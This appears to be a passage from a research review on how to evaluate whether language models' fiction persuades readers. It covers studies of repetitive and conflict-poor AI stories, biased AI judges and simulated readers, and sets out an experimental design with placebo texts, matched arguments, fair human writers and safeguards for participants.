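This was one small model with one prompt, and asking for a "Norwegian story" encourages folklore. But newer models also repeat themselves when the prompt doesn't mention a country. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) used simple requests such as "Write a story" to collect 5,000 stories from each of four models: GPT-5.4-Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, OLMo 7b Thinking and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Mara", "clockmaker" and "librarian". Half had a lighthouse. The name Elias was about 900 times as common as in contemporary novels.

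*Echoes in AI* (2025), which examines 100 GPT-4 continuations of a Kafka story, points out that a single output can seem novel until one reads several from the same prompt. This repetition is a greater problem for an experimenter than for someone reading one story, because 100 stories about lighthouse keepers provide much less variety than their number suggests.

Stereotypes could matter even to someone who reads only one story. A Norwegian may notice that deep pine forests don't usually grow beside fjords, and Green and Brock's experiments linked such "false notes" to lower transportation. Readers elsewhere might find the same forest easy to picture. Both effects are hypotheses, since Rettberg and Wigers did not test the stories on readers.

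### Traits that separate AI from human fiction

In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI stories with the same premises. They took 10,272 short stories from published books and had a model write a prompt that could have produced each one. They gave these prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Including the originals, the collection has 61,608 stories, averaging nearly 5,000 words.

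Gemini 3 Flash answered 304 questions about each story, such as whether the narrator comments on the theme. The researchers checked 240 of its answers against human ones and found high agreement (a kappa of 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A classifier using only the answers about narrative choices, not style, scored 93.2 out of 100 at telling human stories from AI ones. Editing clichés and overblown prose out of 278 Gemini stories barely lowered the classifier's score.

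The table shows some of the largest differences. The effects on transportation in the last column are hypotheses, because Russell and colleagues did not test readers' responses.

| Trait | AI stories | Human stories | Possible effect of the AI tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% | Less absorbing if readers feel lectured |
| No subplots | 79% | 57% | Easier to follow, but with less to wonder about |
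| Emotion conveyed through bodily sensations | 81% | 38% | More absorbing if it helps readers form images |
| Imagery of smell | 82% | 57% | More absorbing, for the same reason |
| Morally ambivalent protagonist | 38% | 59% | Easier to side with the character, but less tension |
| Narrator addresses the reader | 7% | 28% | Fewer interruptions, but less sense of a storyteller |

The hypothesis about imagery has the clearest basis in theory, since mental images are central to Green and Brock's model of persuasion. A human author might write that Marta was afraid, whereas an AI would more often describe her tight chest and cold sweat. But readers who have seen such descriptions many times may notice the cliché instead of picturing her fear.

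Sears and Weisberg's results already provide some evidence against the hypothesis about explained themes, since their readers found the AI stories more absorbing even though these stated their themes more openly. But the AI versions also differed in other ways, so the openness may have helped, made no difference, or done harm that the other differences outweighed.

The five models' stories also differ from one another. Events escalate least in Claude's stories, which might make them less suspenseful, while GPT-5.4's stories often use gossip to move the plot. A finding about how absorbing one model's stories are may therefore not apply to another's.

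### How training reduces conflict

A language model begins as a base model, trained to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Developers then put it through post-training, where it learns from example answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, and rewards for correct solutions. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined how these stages change fiction. They cut off human stories partway through and had four versions of the OLMo 32B model, from the base model to the finished one, write the rest.

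A classifier labelled the main emotion in each sentence. The table gives approximate results for 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*.

| Sentences expressing | Human ending | Base model | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neither, in a neutral tone | 29% | 13% | 45% |

The base model wrote more conflict than the human authors did, while the finished model wrote much less. The finished model also moved from topic to topic in more even steps and varied its style less between stories. It fell about 21 percentage points short of stories from *The New Yorker* in conflict and surprise, but only 6 or 7 points short of two collections of non-professional fiction, which contained less of both. How flat AI fiction looks therefore depends on which human fiction a researcher compares it with.

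Post-training also reduced conflict and surprise in Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. But when continuing *New Yorker* stories, the finished versions still devoted 33% to 39% of their sentences to conflict, surprise or curiosity, not far below the human 41%. The figure for OLMo's finished version was about 20%. Post-training seems to reduce conflict and surprise across models, but it may push only some of them far below the human level.

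It is unclear which part of post-training is responsible for these habits. Hamilton and Mimno searched the post-training data of OLMo 3 and found their 11 words in only 3,053 of 78,958 stories, so a small share of the data can evidently strongly influence a model's fiction. They suggest that training may steer models towards stories without adult content or copyrighted characters, but they did not test this. Developers could presumably change these habits by changing the data, so an evaluator shouldn't treat them as permanent features of AI writing.

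Less conflict should make stories less absorbing, because Kinnebrock and Bilandzic associate conflict with narrativity. This too is a hypothesis, as Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether readers find the continuations flat. The evidence is better for the shortage of personal pronouns that Appel and colleagues found in AI stories, because they also measured transportation, but they did not vary the pronouns.

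### What models do when nobody asks them to persuade

Chatbots could also tell persuasive stories without being asked. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) looked for persuasive techniques in simulated everyday conversations. The researchers turned 40 Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge into opening questions, and had models play both the user and the assistant. The assistants were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3.

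All but three of 7,657 replies written without any instruction to persuade contained at least one of the 40 techniques on the researchers' list. Giving reasons counts as a technique, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds. Logical appeals of this kind appeared in 68.9% of replies, and framing, which means presenting something in a particular light, appeared in 34.3%. Encouragement appeared in 19.6% of replies overall and in 53.1% of those in conversations about mental health.

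Neither storytelling nor testimony from ordinary people was among the six most common techniques in the AI replies, so each appeared in at most a fifth of them. Such testimony was 7.8 percentage points more common in 372 popular human comments on the same Reddit posts, and only 22.6% of those comments used logical appeals. When the researchers told the models to be persuasive, the models relied even more on logic and framing. This suggests that models will write persuasive stories mainly when people request them, at least on topics like these.

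The rates are rough. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the replies, and in a test only about 58% of its labels matched those of human experts. It could assign at most three techniques per reply, so it may have missed brief anecdotes. No real users took part, so the audit can't show whether any of these techniques changed anyone's mind.

### Language models as judges

Testing thousands of stories on people is expensive, so researchers often ask a language model to rate them, but the author's name may bias the ratings. In *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one trivial anecdote in many styles, and had GPT-4 write a version of each. They asked 556 people and 13 models which of two passages better matched a named style, such as science fiction or Cockney. The table shows how often each group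 chose GPT-4's version.

| Labels on the passages | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels changed people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' by 34.3, so both were biased against writing labelled as AI, the models more strongly. In a second experiment, 14 models judged passages written by all 14 and showed a bias of 25.8 points.

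Hiding the author's identity from an AI judge avoids this problem. The exaggerated bias matters more when a researcher uses a model to predict how an AI label will affect readers, because the model could greatly overestimate the effect. The human data in this experiment were choices about style, so they can't be used to test whether AI judges can predict absorption or attitude change.

### Steering a story by its predicted effect on readers

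Li, Kapadia and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, used automatic scores to guide a story while a model was writing it. Their scoring model, GPT-5.4-mini, read human stories piece by piece and rated the suspense or humour of each piece from 0 to 100. They trained a smaller model on these ratings to predict what the next score should be in an unfinished story.

To continue a story, this smaller model sets a target for the next passage, say a suspense score of 70. A writing model, such as GPT-5.5, writes six versions of the passage, and GPT-5.4-mini scores them. The system keeps the version whose score is closest to the target, then repeats the process for the next passage. It aims to reproduce the rises and falls of a human story rather than make every passage as tense as possible. In Marta's story, the target might be low while she changes the remote's battery and high when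 she hears her son coughing.

The method brought the scores 12% to 35% closer to those of human stories, largely without making the stories less coherent. But GPT-5.4-mini both chose the passages and measured the result, so some of the improvement may reflect its quirks instead of what readers would feel.

The researchers compared the model's scores with human judgments in two ways. First, ten people rated suspense and humour at different points in a story. The scores barely predicted which of two points people would rate higher when they differed by less than 10, but did much better when they differed by more than about 20. The researchers then showed people pairs of AI continuations whose scores were more than 20 points apart and asked which better matched the rises and falls of the human version. The model agreed with the majority of five people on 82.5% of the suspense pairs and 72.2%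 of the humour pairs. Guessing would give 50%, though the pairs were chosen to be easy for the model.

These ratings and choices are closer to transportation than judgements of style are. The researchers also cite a 2023 study by Julia Winkler and colleagues that links emotional shifts in a story to greater immersion and to people's intention to share it. The researchers did not measure transportation or attitudes, and they did not ask people to compare all their writing methods directly. A steered story could plausibly be more persuasive, but this is untested.

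### Simulated people who change their minds

A more ambitious substitute is a model that plays a person, receives a persuasive message and reports a new opinion. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compares such simulations with real changes in belief. In the recorded conversations, GPT-5 argued against participants' views on questions such as whether social media makes people stupid, and participants rated their agreement again after each message.

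Ordinary language models were poor stand-ins for people. Their ratings shifted about 8 points more on a 100-point scale when a persuader merely repeated that the claim was true or false than when GPT-5 argued the case. Moore and colleagues did not test mere repetition on people, but it would be surprising if it worked better than arguments.

An alternative simulation keeps explicit probabilities for the claim and several related beliefs, and updates them after each message. Repetition had less effect on it than on the ordinary models. In a ranking of six persuaders, the one that only repeated the claim came first or second when the targets were ordinary models, and last when the target was the new simulation. An evaluator could therefore reach opposite conclusions about a persuader by choosing a different simulation.

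The new simulation's advantage nearly disappeared in the most direct comparison with people. Its average error in predicting 76 participants' beliefs on one topic was 0.143 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.145 for an ordinary model. Its conversations scored as highly for human likeness as real ones, but another language model assigned the scores.

This work used actual attitude change as its standard, but only for arguments. The simulation first splits a message into claims that support or oppose a position. Marta's story contains no explicit claim that people should replace their batteries, so the simulation might have little to process. It also doesn't model how readers become absorbed in a plot.

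### What to automate

Automatic measures are most trustworthy when they describe the text itself. Before researchers compare AI stories with human ones, software could check that both sets contain similar amounts of conflict and dialogue and are equally open about their message. It could also check that a story and its content-matched argument contain the same facts, and remove stories from a collection when too many share a character type, such as a lighthouse keeper. People should still check a sample of the results, as Russell and colleagues did.

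Separate measures are more useful here than a single quality score. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) recommends them for research on stories in general. Persuasion research has a further reason to use them, because vivid imagery and muted conflict may have opposite effects on absorption, and an overall score would hide both.

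Scores for suspense can help discard the dullest drafts, but they can't replace measuring persuasion. Suppose a score correlated at .6 with how absorbed readers felt, and absorption correlated at .35 with their attitudes. If the score had no other connection with attitudes, its correlation with them would be only .6 × .35, or .21, which would account for about 4% of the variation in readers' attitudes. Selecting the highest-scoring stories would also favour any that the software rated more highly than people would.

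Researchers therefore still need human readers to measure transportation, resistance and changes in attitude, both on the day of reading and later. They could also properly test simulated readers by having the simulation predict how much each of many new stories changes opinions, then comparing the predictions with results from people who read the same stories. Nobody appears to have done this yet.

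## Choosing the stories and the comparisons for a test

Suppose researchers want to test whether a language model's fiction can raise support for a law requiring landlords to insulate rented homes. If they only gave people an AI story about a cold flat and then asked what they thought of the law, the researchers would not know what readers would have answered without the story, whether an argument would have worked as well, or whether a human author could have written a more persuasive story.

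### Five groups of readers

A better test randomly assigns each reader to one of five texts:

1. a story by the model that implies the law is needed
2. an argument by the same model that makes the same claims without a plot
3. a placebo story by the same model on an unrelated subject
4. a story by a human writer in favour of the law
5. an argument by a human writer in favour of the law

Everyone then rates their support for the law from 0 to 100. The table shows what researchers can learn by subtracting one group's average from another's.

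| Comparison | What the difference shows |
|---|---|
| AI story minus placebo | How much the AI story changes opinions |
| AI argument minus placebo | How much the AI argument changes opinions |
| AI story minus AI argument | Whether the model is more persuasive with stories |
| AI story minus human story | Whether the model's stories are more persuasive than people's |
| AI argument minus human argument | The same for arguments |

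The placebo differs from the arguments in both form and subject. This matters little, since an unrelated story should hardly affect anyone's view of insulation. But the story has to be unrelated, so it can't be about housing, poverty or new laws.

The placebo should also be as well written as the other stories, or readers may pay less attention to it. If the test covers several policies, a story written for one can be the placebo for another. For example, some people could read a story in favour of longer library hours and then answer the question about insulation. The two policies should have little in common, because a story that increases readers' support for public spending in general could affect their answers on both.

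### Separating the author from the form

An AI story could beat the placebo because the model is generally persuasive, because stories are persuasive, or because the model is especially good at writing persuasive stories. The table shows four hypothetical results. In each, the placebo group averages 50 and readers of the AI story average 58.

| Result | Human argument | Human story | AI argument | AI story | Interaction |
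|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is more persuasive in both forms | 54 | 54 | 58 | 58 | 0 |
| Stories are more persuasive, whoever writes them | 54 | 58 | 54 | 58 | 0 |
| AI is more persuasive only with stories | 54 | 54 | 54 | 58 | 4 |
| AI is less persuasive only with arguments | 58 | 58 | 54 | 58 | 4 |

The overall effect of AI authorship is the average of the two AI texts minus the average of the two human texts. In the top row this is 58 − 54, or 4 points. The overall effect of the story form is the average of the two stories minus the average of the two arguments. In the next row this is 4 points.

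The interaction measures whether the advantage of stories over arguments is larger for the model than for people:

(AI story − AI argument) − (human story − human argument)

In the third row, the interaction is (58 − 54) − (54 − 54), or 4 points. The bottom row has the same interaction, but only because the model writes weak arguments, so researchers need to report all four averages as well as the interaction. They also need more readers to estimate the interaction precisely, because it contains the random error of four averages instead of two.

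This calculation works only if the human and AI texts reach readers in the same way. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) did not meet this condition because it compared chatbots with 30- to 60-second campaign videos.

Greater length alone may make a text much more persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with elite competitive debaters in live text chats. The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and the models 294. The AI still led by 4.1 percentage points after the researchers coached the debaters. The lead fell to zero when the researchers limited the AI to about 51 words per message and made it reply at human speed. Because they changed length and speed together, either could be responsible, but only length is relevant to finished texts.

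### Matching the content

Here is a very short story about the insulation law:

> By January, Ines was heating only the kitchen. Her son did his homework there in his coat. She rang the landlord to ask about the loft, which had no insulation. "It's not me paying your gas bill," he said. The law changed that spring. In October two men carried rolls of insulation up to the loft, and that winter her son did his homework in his bedroom.

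And here is an attempt at a content-matched argument:

> Heating a badly insulated home is so expensive that some tenants heat only one room. Tenants pay for the heating, but they can't insulate the building. Landlords can, but they have little reason to because they don't pay the bills. A law would get the work done, and tenants could afford to heat the whole home.

To check the match, researchers can list the argument's claims and look for each one in the story.

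| Claim | In the story |
|---|---|
| Some tenants can afford to heat only one room | Ines heats only the kitchen |
| Tenants can't insulate the building themselves | Only hinted at, when Ines rings the landlord |
| Landlords have little reason to insulate | The landlord's remark about the gas bill |
| A law would get the work done and make homes warmer | The men bring the insulation, and the son goes back to his bedroom |

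The check turns up a gap, since nobody in the story says that Ines couldn't insulate the loft herself. Researchers could add a line about her lease to the story or remove the claim from the argument. They should also ask people who haven't seen the list to read one of the texts and write down what it implies about rented homes. If most readers of the story miss a claim, researchers should treat it as missing from the story.

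It is best to write the list before either text and have the model use it to write the story and the argument separately. An argument rewritten from a finished story may read like a summary with the interesting parts missing.

The texts should also be about equally long and equally easy to read. Matching their length is hard because a story needs words for people and places. Xu and colleagues used identical wording where they could, but their childcare story still had 671 words and the other text had 521. A researcher can lengthen the argument by explaining its claims more fully, but not by adding new ones. Reading-level formulas, which are based on word and sentence length, can catch large differences in difficulty, but they tend to rate dialogue as easy even when readers have to work out what a character means.

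#### Checking that the forms differ

An argument matched closely to a story can still read like a story. In *Telling Global Public Health Stories*, Barbour, Doshi and Hernández (2015) took four stories from the website of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), on subjects such as malaria in Kenya, and wrote a factual version of each. They replaced the main character with institutions, cut the descriptive language, and made general statements about the disease instead of showing one person's experience of it. Each of the 669 students in the study read one text and rated, on a 6-point scale, whether it had a clear plot and cast of characters. The stories averaged 3.96 and the factual versions 3.29.

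In one of Xu and colleagues' samples, readers rated how much each text was a personal story. The average was 5.54 out of 7 for the stories and 2.76 for the arguments. If an experiment finds that stories and arguments are equally persuasive, a check like this helps to show whether readers saw them as different forms.

Software could provide another check. *ARGUS* (2026) trained classifiers to rate how narrative a text is and to rate features such as suspense and the order of events. It used them on argumentative comments from the Reddit forum r/changemyview, so researchers would first have to confirm that the classifiers work on short stories.

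#### What an argument can't restate

It is fair to object that no argument can contain everything in a story. The boy doing his homework in his coat may make readers feel sorry for him and angry with the landlord. An argument that leaves him out lacks something that might have persuaded people, but one that describes him in the kitchen is turning into a story. Barbour and colleagues acknowledge that turning a text into a narrative changes its characters, structure and imagery all at once.

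Matching the claims in two texts can also make both texts worse. A novelist might cut a landlord's telephone call because it is too obvious, and a campaigner would want to add figures on heating costs. A matched comparison shows whether a given set of claims is more persuasive as a story, but not which form is more persuasive when each is written as well as possible.

Researchers can run a second comparison in which the content is not matched. The policy, maximum length and effort stay the same, but the writers choose their own content and make each text as persuasive as they can. If stories are more persuasive only in this comparison, their advantage probably comes from content that the matching excluded, such as more characters or a more surprising plot. If arguments are more persuasive only in this comparison, extra evidence is a likely reason.

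### Why one story is not enough

Even a perfectly matched pair may give a misleading result, because the effects of choices about persuasive messages vary so much. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed meta-analyses of 30 such choices, covering 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. The choices included whether to use a story, use humour, or mention the opposing side.

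For each choice they calculated a 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain the effect in a new, similar study 95% of the time. When results differ from study to study, this interval is much wider than the confidence interval, which estimates only the average effect.

Stories were slightly more persuasive than non-narrative messages on average (*r* = .067, confidence interval .028 to .105). The prediction interval runs from −.107 to .237, or about −0.2 to 0.5 in *d*. If true effects follow a bell curve, the non-narrative message would be more persuasive in about one comparison in five.

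For 28 of the 30 choices, the prediction interval included effects in both directions. Narrowing the analysis to particular circumstances rarely changed this. With printed stories, for example, the average advantage was .055, but the interval extended down to −.127. The two exceptions among the 30 choices were a sales technique in which the seller briefly confuses the customer before making the pitch, and giving more evidence, which was reliably more persuasive than giving less. An argument with more facts than the story it is compared with would therefore have an unfair advantage.

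These studies differed in their audiences and questions as well as their texts, but Barbour and colleagues' results show how much the texts alone can matter. The researchers asked students how willing they were to share the information, on a 6-point scale. The stories led the factual versions by 0.22, 0.51 and 0.01 points in three pairs and trailed by 0.27 in the fourth. The average lead was 0.12, which could easily be chance. Barbour and colleagues report a significant advantage for stories, but their test appears to have detected differences between individual texts. A researcher who had used only one of these pairs could have concluded that stories make people more willing to share information, less willing, or neither.

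O'Keefe and Hoeken liken the usual practice of testing one pair of messages to studying the differences between men and women by comparing one man with one woman. Recruiting more readers doesn't solve this problem. If the true effects of a model's stories have a standard deviation of 4 points, a single story's true effect will typically be about 4 points from their average. Using 25 stories reduces this error to 4/√25, or 0.8 points.

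### Choosing the topics and stories

Simonsohn (2025) argues in *Stimulus Plots* that five to ten texts can be more than enough for a test if researchers choose them carefully and report the result for each. The aim is to find out whether the texts work for the reason the researchers have in mind. One example is an experiment with 20 pairs of vignettes about whether it is acceptable to reveal someone's secret. On average, people were more willing to reveal intentional acts than accidental ones, but nearly half the pairs showed no such effect. The largest difference was for a man who had cut himself, either on purpose or while chopping vegetables. Simonsohn suspects that readers wanted to get him help, not to punish him.

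The same could happen with insulation. If by far the most persuasive story is about a baby with a lung infection, readers may be responding to a sick child rather than to anything about landlords. Averaging the results over all the stories would hide this.

The right number of stories depends on the claim being tested. A few carefully chosen stories may be enough to test a theory about why stories persuade, but measuring how persuasive a model's stories are in general requires many. Since a model can write many stories easily, researchers can do both by using a large collection and reporting the result for each story.

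It would be better to spread a hundred AI stories across 20 policies than to write them all about insulation, because a test on insulation alone would show only how fiction affects opinions on that topic. Each policy would have five AI stories, five AI arguments, five human stories and five human arguments. With several texts per policy, researchers can tell whether a weak result comes from a difficult topic or a dull story.

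In *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* (2025), Simonsohn and two colleagues also propose a way to choose materials, called Mix-and-Match. Researchers divide the possible materials into categories and sample from each by a procedure that others can repeat. For this test, they could group policies by subject, such as housing, transport and education, and by whether most people already have a firm view on them. They would then draw policies at random from each group instead of picking those that seem to suit a story.

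The model's texts need similar rules:

- Researchers should fix the prompts before they see any output. Because models tend to reuse the same names and settings, the prompts can assign each story a different place and occupation, chosen at random.
- They should decide in advance how many texts to generate and what would disqualify one, such as a missing claim or excessive length. They should then use every text that qualifies and report how many they discarded.
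- They should record the exact model version, its settings and the date, since developers can change a model without changing its name. Gallegos and colleagues, for instance, report that they collected their GPT-4o messages in June 2024.

### How hard to push the model

Researchers can test more than a model's first attempt, even under a rule against picking the best outputs by hand. A well-funded campaign would ask for many drafts and use the best one. Evaluators call the effort to get a system's best performance "elicitation". The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), written for tests of chemical and biological risks, warns that too little elicitation can lead evaluators to underestimate what a model can do.

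Three levels of effort would cover most realistic uses. The lowest is a plain request for a persuasive story, which shows what an ordinary user would get.

At the next level, the model writes several drafts and the researchers keep the best by a rule they set in advance. If readers choose the winner, different readers have to take part in the main test, because chance will usually have inflated the winning draft's score. Suppose a model writes ten drafts whose true effects average 6 points with a standard deviation of 2, and about 40 people read each one. The measured effects might be off by about 4 points. The best draft would then appear to have an effect of about 13 points, but its effect on new readers would typically be little more than 7.

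The highest level is to train the model on data about how much earlier stories changed readers' opinions. The main test must then use new policies as well as new readers, or the model might succeed by repeating what worked for the same policy. This level comes closest to what a well-funded persuader could achieve. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' comparison of AI and human fiction, fine-tuning on authors' books reversed many experts' preferences, so a test without fine-tuning could miss a large improvement.

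The AI arguments need the same treatment as the AI stories at every level, or the comparison will partly measure how much effort researchers put into each form. Matching them takes some care because researchers know more about eliciting good arguments than good stories. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues could tell their models to provide information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier experiments. No prompt for persuasive fiction has been tested as well, so researchers would first have to compare several, using policies that don't appear in the main test.

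### Finding fair human opponents

The human stories in past research are a poor standard for AI, because matching them does not show that a model can match a good author. In *Operational and Conceptual Trends in Narrative Persuasion Research*, Dahlstrom, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2017) examined 199 experiments. Researchers had written the stories themselves in 47.5% of them, and only 20.8% used unaltered professional work. The researchers' stories were more often texts, while the professional ones were more often videos, so written stories may have had a worse reputation than they deserve.

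The choice of opponents can change the result considerably. In one of the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, AI led randomly chosen online workers by 8.2 percentage points, the winners of a persuasion tournament (roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants) by 5.6, and elite debaters by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and could win up to £1,000.

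A similar tournament could find people who write persuasive stories. Literary prizes would be a less reliable guide, because an admired author may have no interest in persuading readers about a topic like insulation. The tournament's finalists should get the same brief as the model, including the aim of persuading readers.

*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, also has useful rules for comparing AI with human experts. It paid 24 experts to study their field for 4 to 16 hours before starting the tasks, gave them the same time and computing budgets as the AI, and barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human standard.

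Human writers need enough time to plan and revise, so their time limit shouldn't match the model's, which can finish a story in seconds. Researchers should report how much time writers had, how much they were paid, and what help they could use. Using the best human attempt is fair only if researchers also use the best of the same number of AI drafts. Banning AI help matters even more than in *TasteVal*, because a writer who pastes in a chatbot's draft would turn the comparison into AI against AI. Having writers work on supervised computers without internet access would prevent this.

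In the matched comparison, the same people can write both the stories and the arguments, so that a difference between the texts doesn't simply reflect a difference between two groups of writers. Few people are equally good at both forms, so in the unmatched comparison it makes more sense to have fiction writers write the stories and debaters or campaign staff write the arguments.

### Adding authorship labels

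In the main test, researchers should give every group the same information about who wrote its text, or give no group any. To test separately whether an AI label weakens stories more than arguments, they can add four groups. Two groups read the AI story and two read the AI argument, and one group in each pair sees a label saying that an AI wrote the text. Researchers then subtract the label's effect on the argument from its effect on the story.

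This experiment needs fewer texts than the main test because each text appears both with and without the label. The stories and arguments should cover the same policies and carry the same label. "Written by an AI model" is better than a label such as "expert AI model", which could help an argument more than a story.

Adding a label that falsely names a human author would show how much a persuader could gain by lying, but it would require deceiving participants and isn't necessary for testing disclosure rules.

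### Protecting participants

A successful test changes people's opinions, so the stories should be about policies where such a change does little harm. Requiring landlords to insulate homes is a reasonable choice if no vote on it is coming up. Testing stories that discourage vaccination or stir up hatred of a minority would be indefensible, even though these are the most worrying uses of AI stories. Researchers can still choose harmless policies that differ in how settled people's opinions are, which gives some idea of whether the results would hold for more divisive subjects.

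Half of the texts could oppose the policy they cover. One might be about a retired couple who can't afford the work the policy requires on the flat they rent out, so they sell it. Using texts on both sides would avoid pushing all the participants in one direction, and show whether the model is equally persuasive on each side.

Ines and her landlord can be fictional, but the claims about rented homes should be true, so researchers should check the list of claims before anyone writes a story from it. The test may then underestimate what a dishonest persuader could do, but participants won't leave with false beliefs about heating or housing law.

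Unlike the people in the Reddit experiment, participants must agree to take part. Researchers can tell everyone beforehand that they may read fiction or opinion, and that some of it may come from an AI. This might make readers more guarded, but it would do so in all five groups. Researchers can explain the purpose more fully at the end, in the debriefing.

In the debriefing, researchers should tell participants who wrote the text, what opinion it was meant to encourage and which parts were invented, and give the best case for the other side. Corrections often leave part of a story's effect in place, so researchers should not assume that the debriefing works. In a small pilot study, they can ask for people's opinions again after the debriefing and compare them with the placebo group's. If a clear difference remains, they can improve the debriefing before recruiting thousands of people.

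If researchers plan to question participants again weeks later, they have to delay the full debriefing until then, because it would interfere with the effect they want to measure. The delay is acceptable when the claims are true and the policy is harmless, but not when participants would spend those weeks believing something false. A model trained on readers' reactions remains a risk after the study ends, but researchers can publish its stories and results without releasing the model.

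## Choosing the outcomes, timing and sample size for a test

Ines's story could give readers a new belief about rented homes, improve their opinion of the insulation law, lead them to plan some action in support of it, or get them to act. A story can succeed on one of these outcomes and fail on another, so researchers should decide in advance which one matters most.

### What to ask

The table ranks four outcomes from the weakest evidence of influence to the strongest.

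| Outcome | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Belief the story implies | "Most landlords would insulate their properties without a law" (agree or disagree) | People can change this belief and still oppose the law |
| Attitude | Support for the law, from 0 to 100 | Expressing support costs nothing |
| Intention | "In the next six months, I will sign a petition for this law" | Many people never follow through |
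| Costly act | Signing a real petition, or giving part of a bonus to a charity that insulates homes | Few people do it, so the test needs more readers |

Attitude is usually the best main outcome because it is what the story is meant to change, and a 100-point scale can register small shifts. The best second outcome is an action that takes effort or money, such as signing a petition or donating, because people are less likely to do this just to please a researcher. But if 10% of the placebo group and 13% of the story's readers sign a petition, detecting the difference reliably takes about 1,800 people per group. If some texts oppose the law, participants should be able to choose between a petition for it and one against it.

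Several questions about the same outcome give a steadier score than one. Ooms, Hoeks and Jansen (2019), in *Hey, that could be me*, measured attitudes to donating to a cancer charity by asking how useful, good, important and effective it was. They measured intention with two statements, one that the reader planned to donate in the next half year and one that the reader would do so. Researchers should also add a question about feelings, since *The Experience of Emotional Shifts in Narrative Persuasion* linked transportation particularly to the emotional side of attitudes.

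A test that measures behaviour needs a control group as much as one that measures opinions. In *Characterizing donation behavior from psychophysiological indices of narrative experience* (Correa, Stone and colleagues, 2015), 49 people watched one of two versions of a filmed story about a night janitor assaulted by a powerful man. Afterwards, 34.7% of them donated to a related charity. Everyone who was asked to donate had seen the story, so the experiment can't show how many would have donated without it.

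Researchers should name the main outcome publicly before collecting data. If they test four unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold and the story affects none of them, there is a 19% chance that at least one will look significant.

### Why transportation and liking can't replace attitudes

Transportation and liking are process measures, which describe the experience of reading. They don't show whether a reader's opinion changed or in which direction. A story about the retired couple who have to sell their flat could absorb readers as much as Ines's story but lower support for the law, and a good placebo story could absorb them just as much without changing their opinions.

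The Transportation Scale also works badly for comparing stories with arguments. One of its statements is about wanting to learn how the narrative ended, which makes little sense for a four-sentence argument about heating bills.

A change in transportation may affect one opinion but not a closely related one. Isberner and colleagues showed 56 people a 23-minute film about a man born without arms or legs who becomes a circus star. Those who first read a positive review were more transported than those who read a negative one, averaging 6.05 against 5.36 out of 7. Their belief that they controlled their own lives rose by 0.28 points on a 6-point scale, compared with 0.06 in the other group. But their confidence in handling difficult situations rose by about the same amount in both groups. A researcher who had measured only transportation would have expected both beliefs to rise more in the group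 that read the positive review.

Process measures still help explain a result, but they should come after the attitude questions, as in Green and Brock's experiments. Otherwise, asking readers how much the story moved them could influence what they say about the law.

### What mediation analysis leaves open

Mediation analyses of stories usually rely on how transported readers say they were. Random assignment makes the story's readers comparable with the placebo group, but it does not make highly transported readers comparable with less transported ones.

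Suppose half of Ines's readers once lived in a cold flat. They average 6 on transportation, and the story raises their support for the law by 8 points. The other half average 4, and their support rises by 2 points. An analyst would estimate from this that each extra point of transportation adds 3 points of support. But the first group might have been persuaded because they recognised their own experience, and distracting them until they scored 4 might not have changed how much their support rose.

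Asking about the law before the story wouldn't solve this, since both halves might have started with the same opinion. Cause and effect may also run the other way, because readers who agree with a story may later remember it as more absorbing. Ashkinaze and colleagues attributed the effect to closeness rather than transportation, but their mediation analysis has the same weakness.

*The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative* points out that statisticians have criticized conventional mediation analysis for decades. It recommends investigating mediation through the design of the experiment. For transportation, that means giving everyone the same story but making it harder for a randomly chosen group to become absorbed in it.

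### Making the same story less absorbing

Researchers have found it easier to reduce transportation than to increase it. Green and Brock asked some readers to imagine themselves as an actor playing a character, but this did not reliably make them more transported. Green and Appel conclude that instructions and extra tasks can impair transportation but have not raised it above its normal level. They describe several ways to lower it:

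- **Scrambling the story.** Putting parts of a story in random order makes it less transporting, but also harder to follow. The order of events is not all that matters, since viewers of *Memento* and *Pulp Fiction* were less transported when researchers rearranged the scenes chronologically.
- **Redirecting attention.** In a 2010 experiment by Sestir and Green, viewers who concentrated on a film clip's colour scheme were less transported than those who imagined being inside the film. They identified with the character about as much, so this task could help to separate the two states.
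- **Adding a task.** Hamby and colleagues (2017) had some readers count how often a particular number appeared at the bottom of the screen. Others began counting only after the story ended. Transportation fell only among those who counted while reading.
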